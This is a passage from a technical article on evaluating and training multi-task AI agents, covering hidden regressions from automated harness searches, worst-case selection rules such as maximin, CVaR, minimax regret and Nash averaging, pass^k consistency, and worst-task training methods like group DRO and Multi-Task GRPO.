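The model had not changed. Most of the damage came from checks the search had built into the harness. SWT-Bench requires the agent to submit tests and leave the program's source code alone, so the search added a check that rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. Fixing a bug requires changing the source code, so the check blocked every correct answer on SWE-Bench. When Zhao and colleagues added this one check to their best SWE-Bench harness, its score fell from 96% to zero.

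They tested other learned changes in the same way. A workflow from FeatureBench, which blocked commands such as pip, curl and git, lowered the score to 66% and more than tripled the running time. With time-management rules, the score was 96%, but the agent was 79% slower. To find out why cases that had passed before the second stage failed after it, the researchers studied 520 records of attempts. Conflicting checks, reminders and submission rules accounted for 87.1% of these failures, and conflicting workflows for 8.2%.

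The samples were small, with 50 cases each from SWE-Bench and SWT-Bench and 30 from FeatureBench. One case therefore changes a score by 2 points on the first two benchmarks and 3.3 on the third. Chance could explain small differences between the methods, but not a fall from 94% to 32%. The search had also tuned the harness on the same 50 SWE-Bench cases that produced the 94%, so this figure probably overstates the agent's general ability at code repair.

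The search in this experiment worked on one task at a time, so the earlier task had no weight in selection during the second stage. The experiment therefore did not test selection by an average across tasks. If the search had averaged SWE-Bench and FeatureBench equally, a 62-point fall on SWE-Bench would have needed a rise of more than 62 points on FeatureBench. AHE's best harness reached only 30% on FeatureBench, so the search would almost certainly have rejected the change.

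Selecting agents by average score limits how far performance on one task can fall, but doesn't rule out a large loss. In a suite of ten equally weighted tasks, gains of seven points on each of nine tasks would offset a 62-point loss on the tenth. Smaller losses are easier to offset. When Wang and colleagues ran HyperAgents with MiniSWE on coding work, the search scored each version by its average on 50 training cases. The final agent had slightly more successful attempts on those cases than the starting agent, but the number of cases solved at least once fell by two.

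*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses when agents were evolved on a sequence of tasks. In one experiment, GEPA first adapted an agent to requests with missing information, which the agent had to ask the user for, and its score on these requests rose by 15.5 points. GEPA then adapted the agent to requests with nothing missing, where needless questions counted against it, and its score on the first kind of request fell by 13.0 points. Its average across both kinds still ended 4.5 points higher than at the start.

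A harness can avoid some of these conflicts if it detects which type of task it has been given. In an early version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Meta-Harness wrote a rule that required source code for repair jobs and tests for test-writing jobs. The rule identified test-writing jobs by a fixed phrase in the benchmark's instructions. Once the researchers varied the wording, the search no longer produced such rules.

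### Telling forgetting from a software fault

An agent's score can also collapse because its software breaks. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) saved an agent's harness at six points during an AHE search and reran each version on the same 80 training cases. The search made five passes through these cases, which included command-line work and expert-level questions in mathematics and physics.

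| Version | Cases solved | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 34 | 4 |
| After pass 1 | 38 | 7 |
| After pass 2 | 37 | 8 |
| After pass 3 | 42 | 6 |
| After pass 4 | 6 | 66 |
| End | 43 | 5 |

The error column suggests that a message-format problem caused the agent to lose nearly all its solved cases in the fourth pass. The search had changed how the harness inserted messages into the model's context, and another part of the software could not process the new format. Once the search corrected the format in the fifth pass, the agent recovered most of the lost cases at the same time. With only the solved column, a reader might think the agent had forgotten how to solve the cases and then relearned. A report that compared only the first and last versions would have missed both the loss and the recovery.

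The lasting losses were much smaller. Compared with the starting agent, the final agent solved 13 more cases and failed four that the starting agent had solved. One of those four still ended in a software error, so at most three look like ordinary forgetting. Each agent tried each case only once, so some of the 13 gains and four losses may be due to luck.

A search can end before it repairs a fault it introduced. Zheng and colleagues ran another search with only the expert-level questions. An intermediate version did better than the starting agent, but a similar message fault left the final version with a score of zero on every test. Selecting by any average would rule out that version. The replay is still useful for diagnosing the failure, because a developer can fix a message format in a few lines, whereas an agent that has lost a skill may need different instructions or further training.

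### Reporting gains and losses beside the average

The simplest remedy for hidden losses is to report the gains and losses separately beside the average, whether for tasks or for individual test cases. For the company's two candidates, dividing the total gains and losses worked out earlier by the five tasks gives:

| Compared with agent A | Mean gain | Mean loss | Change in the mean | Largest single loss |
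|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Candidate B** | 12.8 | 8.8 | +4.0 | 40 |
| **Candidate C** | 1.6 | 11.2 | −9.6 | 56 |

A manager who saw only the +4.0 could think B is a slightly better version of A. The other columns show that B is a very different agent, and they require no further tests because the scores are already in the table.

In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report gains and losses separately. They evolved one harness with several methods and tested the results on 113 new coding cases, where the original harness scored 73.2%. A method called Self-Harness gained 13.3 points and lost 13.0, for a net gain of 0.3. Their own method, TransHarness, gained slightly less, 13.0 points, but came out ahead because it lost only 9.7, for a net gain of 3.2 after rounding.

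Losses matter more as agents improve, because a strong agent has more successes to lose and fewer failures to repair. Let *p* be the starting agent's success rate, *r* the share of its failures that the new version repairs, and *q* the share of its successes that the new version breaks. Xia and colleagues show that the change in the average is then

(1 − *p*)·*r* − *p*·*q*.

If the starting agent succeeds half the time, the average rises whenever *r* is larger than *q*. If it succeeds 73.2% of the time, the average rises only when *q* is less than about 37% of *r*.

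Chance can also produce gains and losses. An agent with an even chance of solving each of 100 cases will, on average, gain 25 and lose 25 between two runs, even if nothing about it changes. For an unchanged agent with an average success rate of 73.2%, the expected gains and losses could be as high as 19.6 points each, depending on how its successes are spread across the cases. Self-Harness's 13.3 and 13.0 could therefore be mostly noise. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran unchanged web-browsing agents three times and found that average scores also varied, by up to 6.7 points between the best and worst runs.

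A direct way to measure this noise is to rerun the old agent and count its gains and losses against its earlier results. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, a study of simulated trading. They measured how much agents lost on one kind of trading problem after learning from other kinds, then subtracted the losses of an agent that never updated itself. Eight of the nine methods had smaller losses than this control, so without it, ordinary variation could have been mistaken for forgetting.

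The ninth method, SkillOpt, shows why a report should list the largest losses as well as the mean. Its mean loss was only 0.53 higher than the control's on the benchmark's scale, but in the worst tenth of results the difference was 5.2. Category totals can also hide large losses. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that only a case-by-case comparison can identify which previously stable cases got worse.

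Wang and colleagues used the same information in a search. Their revised version of A-Evolve breaks exact ties between parents by choosing the one with the fewest regressed cases. The revised version raised Avg@8 by 3.5 to 7.9 points in the four pairings of harness and benchmark, but still lost between one and five cases in each. The tie-break was one of four changes to the method, so its contribution is unknown. It also counts every regressed case equally, whether the agent got one character wrong or left a customer's request unfinished, so a developer has to read the list of cases to tell such losses apart.

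## Choosing by the weakest task

Someone who reads a list of gains and losses still has to decide which losses to accept. A worst-case rule settles this in advance by ranking agents on their lowest scores alone. The simplest such rule is maximin, short for "maximise the minimum". It gives each agent its lowest task score,

*L*(*i*) = min(*s*(*i*, 1), *s*(*i*, 2), …, *s*(*i*, *n*)),

and chooses the agent for which *L* is highest. In the company's table the lowest scores are 66 for A, 26 for B and 10 for C, so the company keeps A. To beat A, B would have to score above 66 on permissions, web research and data entry. More points in programming would not help.

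Maximin cannot separate two agents with the same lowest score. Suppose a new candidate scores 66 on permissions and 100 on the other four tasks. It ties with A, although it is far better at four tasks and worse at none. An extension called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on, so the new candidate wins by 100 to 66. But if the candidate had scored 65 on permissions, it would lose to A under both rules, because both compare the lowest scores first.

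The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, dates it to the 1940s, when statistical decision theory was new. A statistician often has to choose a procedure without knowing which probability distribution produced the data. Wald's *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945) proposed choosing the procedure whose largest expected loss, across the possible distributions, is smallest. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) then derived such procedures from the theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

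For the company, the tasks take the place of the unknown distributions. Maximin suits a buyer who cannot tell which kind of work will matter most and wants the agent that does best in the worst case. This argument is weaker for a company that knows its mix of work, because it can calculate what each agent would deliver. Philosophers have also defended maximin on the separate moral ground that the worst-off should be helped first.

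### From the minimum back to the mean

The game also connects maximin to the average. An opponent who sees one agent's scores and wants to make its weighted mean as low as possible would put all the weight on the weakest task. The weighted mean then equals the lowest score, and no other weights can make it lower. An agent's minimum score is therefore its weighted mean under the least favourable weights.

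*Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021) uses the same identity to train models. During training, the weakest task can change from one step to the next. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the worst data source changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps on average, depending on the training method. When a company chooses among finished agents, the scores are fixed, so the opponent needs to choose only once for each agent.

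Restricting the opponent produces a whole family of rules. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) judges an agent by its weighted mean under the least favourable weights in some allowed set *W*:

*R*(*i*) = the smallest value, over all *w* in *W*, of *w*(1)·*s*(*i*, 1) + … + *w*(*n*)·*s*(*i*, *n*).

If *W* contains only equal weights, the opponent has no choice and the result is the ordinary mean. If *W* contains every possible weighting, the result is the minimum. Capping the weight of any single task gives rules between the mean and the minimum. The opponent puts as much weight as the cap allows on the agent's lowest score, then on the next lowest, until the weights add up to 1. With a cap of one half, the result is the average of the two lowest scores.

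| Most weight allowed on one task | Resulting rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/5 | Mean of all five | 66 | 70 | 56.4 |
| 1/4 | Mean of the four lowest | 66 | 63 | 53.5 |
| 1/3 | Mean of the three lowest | 66 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 1/2 | Mean of the two lowest | 66 | 45 | 39 |
| 1 | Minimum | 66 | 26 | 10 |

The average of a fixed share of the worst results is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance. With five tasks, averaging the two lowest scores covers the worst 40%.

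The company doesn't have to choose an exact cap. For a cap *c* between 1/5 and 1/4, B's result is 98 − 140*c*, which falls below 66 once *c* exceeds about 23%. A therefore wins under any higher cap, up to 100%, and B wins only if the company weights all five tasks almost equally.

CVaR still lets high scores offset low ones, though less than the mean does. An agent with zero for permissions and 100 for everything else averages 66.7 on its three lowest tasks, so it would narrowly beat A under a cap of one third. Under a cap of one half, it would score 50 and lose. CVaR also protects less against failure on a single task if the share of tasks it averages stays fixed while the suite grows. The worst 40% of fifty tasks is twenty tasks, so complete failure on one of them lowers an agent's result by at most five points. A company worried about such failures should therefore fix the number of tasks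 it averages rather than the share.

### When one task is hard for every agent

A single task that no agent can do is enough to make maximin unreliable. Suppose the company adds a sixth task with 50 test cases, and A solves one, B three and C two, for scores of 2, 6 and 4. These are now the agents' lowest scores, so maximin picks B because it solved two more cases than A. B's poor score on permissions no longer affects the choice. Leximin would change the choice only if A had matched B's score on the new task.

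*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, includes a reliability measure that counts a test case only if the agent gets every decision right on all three attempts. On one class of cases, 11 of the 13 agents scored zero on this measure, and the best agent scored 11%. If that class were a task in a score table, maximin would tie those 11 agents at zero however well they did on other tasks.

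Minimax regret deals with this problem by measuring each agent against what the other candidates achieved. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 as an alternative to Wald's rule. An agent's regret on a task is the best score any candidate reached there minus its own score, and the rule picks the agent whose largest regret is smallest. For the original five tasks, the regrets are:

| | Code repair | Test writing | Web research | Data entry | Permissions | Largest |
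|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent A** | 32 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| **Candidate B** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| **Candidate C** | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 56 |

A wins again. The sixth task would not change this, because the best score on it is 6, so no agent's regret there can exceed 6. Similarly, no agent's regret on the hard class in *DMAIC-Bench* could exceed about 11 points.

Minimax regret protects against collapse less reliably than the table suggests. A's largest regret comes from programming, and the rule counts a point lost there the same as a point lost on permissions. If A had scored 57 on the two programming tasks, its largest regret would have been 41, and the company would have replaced it with B.

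The rule also does not reveal a failing that all the candidates share. If the company had retired A and were choosing between B and C, the best permissions score would be B's 26. B's largest regret would then be only four points, on research and data entry, even though B would overstep its permissions as often as before.

Faulty tests also cause problems. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from a project on agent reliability, reports that safety and predictability scores rose almost universally once the researchers removed cases with grading errors. If a faulty grader fails every agent, the fault adds nothing to any agent's regret. But if it passes one agent and fails the others, perhaps because of how they format their answers, each of the others gets a large, unwarranted regret. Under either rule, someone should check the deciding task by hand before acting on the result.

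### Four rules on one benchmark

These rules also disagree on measured scores. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a team tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 business requests such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried every request 20 times. An attempt passes only if it leaves the business's records in exactly the right state, with no missing or extra changes. The requests fall into five domains of about 100 cases each, which can serve as five tasks:

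| | Retail | Car insurance | Booking | Bank IT | Consulting IT and HR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 62.7 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.7 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 59.1 | 57.5 |

The four rules give these results for the same models:

| | Mean | Minimum | Mean of two lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | **66.5** | 50.0 | 57.9 | 18.2 |
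| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 54.6 | **58.6** | **11.6** |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9 | **57.5** | 58.3 | 14.6 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest mean and leads in three of the five domains, but its weak result on bookings keeps it from first place under the other three rules. GPT-5.6-sol has the highest minimum, though it leads in no domain, and GPT-5.4 wins under the other two rules. The standard error of each domain score is about four points, so another set of requests could easily produce a different winner under any of the four rules. Claude Opus 5's 18-point deficit to GPT-5.4 on bookings is too large to explain by sampling error.

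The regrets depend on which other models are in the comparison. GPT-5.6-sol's largest regret is 14.6, its gap behind Kimi-K3 in retail, which is slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 14.2. Without Kimi-K3, GPT-5.6-sol's largest regret would drop to 13.1, putting it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mean and the minimum don't have this problem because they use only an agent's own scores.

The minimum depends heavily on how finely the evaluator divides the work. If each of the 507 requests counted as a separate task, every model's minimum would be zero, because every model failed at least 31 requests on all 20 attempts. Maximin would then tie Claude Opus 5 with Mistral-Large-3, which succeeds in under 5% of attempts. Merging tasks can raise the minimum. If the company in the example pooled permissions and data entry with equal weight, B's lowest score would rise from 26 to 45.

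### Noise in the minimum

Random error affects the minimum more than the mean. When an evaluator averages several scores, lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. The minimum tends to come from the task where the agent had the worst luck, so it is usually lower than the agent's true lowest score.

The size of this effect follows from a standard formula, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) applies to agents. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each of *N* independent attempts, the variance of its measured success rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For a true score of 66 and 50 test cases per task, the standard error is the square root of 0.66 × 0.34 / 50, or about 6.7 points. If an agent's true score is 66 on each of five tasks, its lowest measured score will average about 58. With fifty such tasks, the lowest will average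 about 51, even though the agent's true score on every task is still 66.

The error is also larger for an agent whose true scores are similar on all five tasks, because an unlucky result on any of them can lower its minimum. Suppose a rival's true scores are 60 on one task and 90 on the other four. Its lowest measured score will almost always come from the first task, so its expected minimum is close to 60. That is above A's expected minimum of 58, even though A's true minimum is six points higher than the rival's.

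Averaging the two lowest scores reduces the error, bringing A's expected result to about 60. Testing more cases reduces it further, and with 500 cases per task, A's expected minimum would be between 63 and 64. Running the same 50 cases repeatedly is easier but helps less. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, extra attempts remove the luck in how an agent performs, but not the luck in which cases the tester included. If an agent always solves some cases and never solves the others, repeating them adds no information.

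### One set of weights for all agents

In DRO the opponent can choose different weights for each agent. Nash averaging also uses an opponent, but applies the same weights to every agent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging mainly because ordinary averages depend on how many similar tasks a suite contains. This weakness affects the company's table, where B scores 98 on both code repair and test writing. If the company merged them into a single programming task, B's mean would fall from 70 to 63 and A would win.

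Nash averaging treats the score table as a game between two players. One chooses an agent, or a random mix of agents, to get a high score, while the other chooses a task, or a random mix of tasks, to keep the score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Each task's weight is its share of the second player's equilibrium mix, and an agent's Nash average is the weighted mean of its scores.

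In the company's table, the first player picks A, because any other choice would score below 66 if the second player chose permissions. But several task mixes are in equilibrium with A, and B scores 26 under one of them and as much as 66 under others. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate how Nash averaging treats copies with three agents that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The three are equally good and have equal plain averages. If one agent is copied, the agent that beats it has two easy opponents instead of one, so its average rises above the rest. Nash averaging splits the copied agent's weight between the two copies, so the agents remain tied. When they applied the method to 20 players on 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best learning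 agents. They concluded that the suite contains too many games that current agents play well.

The drawback is that the second player may ignore most of the tasks. Lanctot and colleagues measured this with eight learning agents on 54 Atari games, rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. Only four games received any weight: Assault (36%), Boxing (29%), Breakout (26%) and Venture (9%). Four of the eight agents tied for first place. When the researchers added a random player and a human to the table, the method again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was from the original four. Without the rescaling, all the weight would have gone to Skiing, where every agent's score is a large negative number.

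The pattern was similar for language models. AgentBench tests them as agents on eight tasks, including database work and lateral-thinking puzzles. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, 13.5% on household tasks and none on the other six. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping, yet Nash averaging tied it with GPT-3.5-turbo, a generally weaker model. Any other model could have failed completely at any of the six tasks with no weight without lowering its Nash average.

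Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call Nash "a harsh master" and note that the user loses control of the weights. They also show that a slight change in the data can make the equilibrium jump. The loss of control is the most serious objection for a company that cares about one task above all, because the company cannot ensure that permissions get any weight.

### Repeated attempts at one test case

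Evaluators can also apply a minimum to repeated attempts at the same test case. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the highest result in *k* attempts is 1 when at least one attempt succeeds, and the lowest is 1 only when all of them do. The chance of at least one success is pass@*k*, which the Pass@8 figures above estimate. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed, the stricter measure that Anthropic describes, is pass^*k*. For a case that the agent solves with probability *p*,

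pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

The two measures move apart quickly as *k* grows, and Li and colleagues' 20 attempts per request show how much the choice between them matters for current models:

| | Single attempts that succeed | Cases solved at least once in 20 | Cases solved all 20 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
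| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 succeed about equally often on single attempts, but the number of cases solved in all 20 attempts is nearly twice as high for Claude Opus 5. Of the models in the table, Kimi-K3 solves the most cases at least once but the fewest all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single attempts but second on consistency. The programmer who can throw away bad drafts might therefore prefer Kimi-K3, while the bank might prefer Claude Opus 5.

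An average success rate is not enough to calculate these figures. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every case, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. It does so on nearly half the cases because most of its successes come from cases it always solves. The evaluator has to calculate pass^*k* for each case and then average the results, which takes several attempts per case. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that papers too often report a success rate from a single run.

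The pass^*k* score also depends on how evaluators estimate it. A common method raises each case's observed success rate to the power *k*, so a case with 19 successes in 20 attempts adds 0.36 to the pass^20 total even though the agent failed once. This method gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.6%, although the model solved only 25.2% of cases every time. Li and colleagues use this method because the stricter estimate gives no credit for a case with fewer than *k* successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

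Like any minimum, pass^*k* is sensitive to faults outside the agent. The benchmark counts interface errors and other system failures as failed attempts. If such faults spoiled 1% of attempts at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only about 82%. When the agent itself causes the failures, however, the steep fall correctly reflects how the chance of at least one failure grows over repeated work. An agent that stays within its permissions in 99% of jobs has about a 37% chance of doing so in every one of 100 independent jobs.

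## Training an agent to raise its weakest task

A developer who applies a worst-case rule can only choose among existing agents, all of which may do badly at the same task. The developer can instead use the worst-case objective to train a better agent. The methods below change the model's parameters, whereas the searches described earlier rewrote an agent's harness.

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. To raise the weakest task, a training program alternates between two steps:

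1. Update the model on a weighted sum of its task losses.
2. Check how well the model now does on each task, and shift weight towards the tasks where it does worst.

The second step does what the opponent does in the worst-case rules above. The program shifts the weights gradually because each check uses a small sample and the weakest task can change as the model learns.

### Group DRO

Most of these methods build on group DRO, in the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A developer first divides the training examples into groups. Each time the program draws examples from group *g*, it raises that group's weight according to the loss,

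*q*(*g*) ← *q*(*g*) · exp(*η* · loss(*g*)),

where *η* controls the speed. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model with the loss multiplied by *q*(*g*). The extra work adds less than 5% to the running time.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by assuming that men have dark hair. On new photographs, the results were:

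| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO did not help. Both models had learned to classify nearly every training photograph correctly, including those of blond men, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the weights made no difference. Group DRO worked with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The model then made some errors in training, and the weights kept those errors from falling mainly on one group.

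An agent developer could have the same problem with a small set of permissions cases. A model that memorises them gets a near-perfect training score, so the program moves weight to other tasks, even if the model still oversteps its permissions in new situations.

A simpler approach is to give rare groups more weight from the start and keep those weights fixed. On the photographs, after further tuning of both methods, fixed weights came fairly close to group DRO, with 83.3% accuracy on the worst group against 88.9%. But on a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, fixed weights gave 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

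Michel and colleagues applied group DRO to separate tasks in 2021 and found two further problems. Training can get stuck on a task that is hard for any model, at the expense of the rest. It can also swing back and forth between two tasks when progress on one undoes progress on the other. Their method, Lookahead-DRO, estimates how a training step on each task would affect the others before it sets the weights. If the worst task has stopped improving, the method spreads weight over the remaining tasks. On a set of image tasks, it matched group DRO's worst-task accuracy without lowering the average, although the differences between methods were smaller for larger models.

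### Multi-Task GRPO

Developers now train many language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of several answers, and a program gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

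Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, adapt this method to protect the weakest of several tasks. If *J*(*k*) is the model's expected reward on task *k*, their starting point is to

maximise (*J*(1) + … + *J*(*K*)) / *K*, subject to |*J*(*j*) − *J*(*k*)| ≤ *ε* for every pair of tasks.

In other words, the model should have the highest possible average while no two tasks differ by more than *ε*. This is hard to enforce directly during training, so the researchers turn it into a game. The model tries to maximise, and an opponent who chooses the task weights *z* tries to minimise,

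*z*(1)·*J*(1) + … + *z*(*K*)·*J*(*K*) + *ε*·*D*(*z*),

where *D*(*z*) is the total weight that the opponent has moved away from equal shares. Moving weight costs the opponent *ε* per unit, so it pays only between tasks whose rewards differ by more than *ε*. Suppose three tasks have rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and *ε* is 0.2. The opponent moves all the weight from the first task to the third, but leaves the second task's share alone because its reward is only 0.1 higher than the third's. If *ε* is zero, moving weight is free and the opponent puts everything on the third task.

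The game has an advantage over the original problem, where making the model worse at its best task can satisfy a strict limit on gaps. The opponent in the game cannot use negative weights, so lowering the reward on any task never improves the model's result.

#### One step of the weights

Group DRO uses the loss to set the weights, but the GRPO loss is unsuitable for this. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a prompt and all are wrong. Each reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0. If all eight are right, each reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so every advantage is again 0. A task that the model always fails can therefore have the same loss as one it always solves. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by using the rewards to set the weights instead.

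The program stores a number *ξ*(*k*) for each task and calculates the weights as *z*(*k*) = exp(*ξ*(*k*)) / (exp(*ξ*(1)) + … + exp(*ξ*(*K*))). This keeps every weight positive and makes them add up to 1. In the strict worst-task version, where *ε* is zero, each step is

*ξ*(*k*) ← *ξ*(*k*) − *β* · *z*(*k*) · (*J*(*k*) − weighted mean reward).

For the three rewards above, with equal starting weights and a step size *β* of 5, chosen to make the change easy to see, one step gives:

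| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reward minus the mean of 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Change in *ξ* | −0.50 | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| New weight | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

If the rewards stayed the same, four more steps would bring the weights to about 0.05, 0.23 and 0.73. The second task would lose weight along with the first, even though it is nearly as weak as the third. Strict worst-task training therefore tends to concentrate on a single task until another becomes worse. When Ramesh and colleagues tried it on three kinds of puzzle, one kind received almost no weight for most of the run.

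#### Two corrections

Multi-Task GRPO corrects this by also tracking improvement. It replaces the reward in the weight step with

*s*(*k*) = recent improvement on task *k* + *λ* · *J*(*k*),

where improvement is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest update. With *λ* at 0.2, the three rewards contribute 0.16, 0.08 and 0.06. If the third task has just improved by 0.05 and the others have not moved, its signal rises to 0.11, and the second task gains the most weight. A task that is weak but learning quickly then doesn't crowd out one that is stuck. Larger values of *λ* bring the method closer to strict worst-task training.

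The second correction deals with training prompts whose answers all get the same reward. The model learns nothing from these prompts under GRPO, and some tasks have many more of them than others. When the researchers used the new weights without this correction, ARC, a set of puzzles about inferring a rule from examples, had a mean weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts.

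Multi-Task GRPO therefore includes a sampler that sets a quota of useful prompts for each task and keeps drawing until it fills the quotas or reaches a limit. It also generates extra prompts to offset the expected waste, so if 75% of a task's prompts have been useless, it generates four times as many as it needs.

#### What the method achieved

The first experiment trained a model with three billion parameters on ARC, logic puzzles and an arithmetic game called Countdown. One of the comparison methods was DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards useless prompts and draws replacements without regard to task. The researchers also tested each correction separately:

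| Method | Accuracy on the worst task |
|---|---:|
| GRPO | 30.3% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% |
| GRPO with the sampler and equal weights | 54.6% |
| Multi-Task GRPO | 58.8% |

On the weakest task, the full method beat GRPO by about 28 points and DAPO by about 6, and it also improved average accuracy. Most of the gain over GRPO came from the sampler, which filters out and replaces useless prompts. With equal task weights, which don't favour the weakest task, the sampler produced 24 of the 28 points and raised average accuracy from 52.0% to 68.9%. Adaptive weights without the sampler lowered the average to 43.9%. A developer whose agent performs unevenly across tasks should therefore check how much useful data each task supplies before trying worst-case training.

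In a second experiment, the same model trained on easy, medium and hard versions of the three tasks. The worst of the nine tasks reached 46.3% with *λ* at 1.2, 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 higher than with DAPO. This time the average fell as *λ* rose. At lower values of *λ*, the method did worse than DAPO on the easy tasks and better on the hard ones. When the model trained on one family of tasks at a time, its worst task reached at most 41.1%, and it lost accuracy on earlier families as it trained on later ones.

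A third experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model and a mix of mathematics, science questions and ARC. Accuracy on the worst task was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO.

Each puzzle task had only 200 test cases, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The method's lead over DAPO in the first experiment could therefore be partly luck, but a lead in all three experiments is more convincing. Each step takes about 10% longer than with DAPO, but the method reached 50% on the worst task of the first experiment in 38.6 hours, while DAPO needed 98. All of these tasks have answers that a program can check, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work for an agent that sends messages or edits files.

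### Other choices of group and signal

Three other methods from 2026 also shift effort towards weak groups, but define a group differently. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group mathematics problems by how often the current model solves them at least once in eight attempts. Zang and colleagues treat each source of training data as a group. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, train agents that control simulated robots and treat each job, such as walking or opening a window, as a group.

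| Method | Group | Signal that shifts the effort | What changes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Named task | Reward and recent improvement | Each task's share of useful prompts |
| Panaganti and colleagues | Problems of similar difficulty | Smoothed GRPO loss | Strength of updates, or attempts per problem |
| Zang and colleagues | Data source | Recent loss, plus a bonus for sources not sampled lately | Source of the next batch |
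| Corrado and colleagues | Robot-control task | Distance from a target score | Amount of practice on each task |

Difficulty bins need no labels, and problems move between them as the model improves. Panaganti and colleagues tested two methods separately. The first makes some bins count more in each update, and the second gives some bins more attempts while keeping the average at four per problem. On models of three sizes, each method raised the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13%, approximately, over GRPO. For the middle model, the share was 56.3% with GRPO, 63.7% with the first method and 62.3% with the second. In a smaller study of the first method, single-attempt accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

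These gains came even though the signal is the GRPO loss, which Ramesh and colleagues reject. The bins may make up for some of its weakness, because they already separate problems by success rate. But improving the worst bin need not improve the weakest task. If a model is bad at keeping to permissions, for example, the relevant prompts could be spread over several bins or share one with difficult algebra.

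Zang and colleagues focus on how quickly the weakest source changes. They judge a training run by its dynamic minimax regret, which is the sum of the worst source's loss at every step minus the total for the best achievable model. Regret here is measured against that ideal model, not against rival agents. Suppose two sources alternate between losses of 1 and 0, so that one is at 1 whenever the other is at 0. Each averages 0.5 over the run, so a measure based on each source's average would be 0.5. Dynamic regret instead uses the worst loss at each step, which is always 1.

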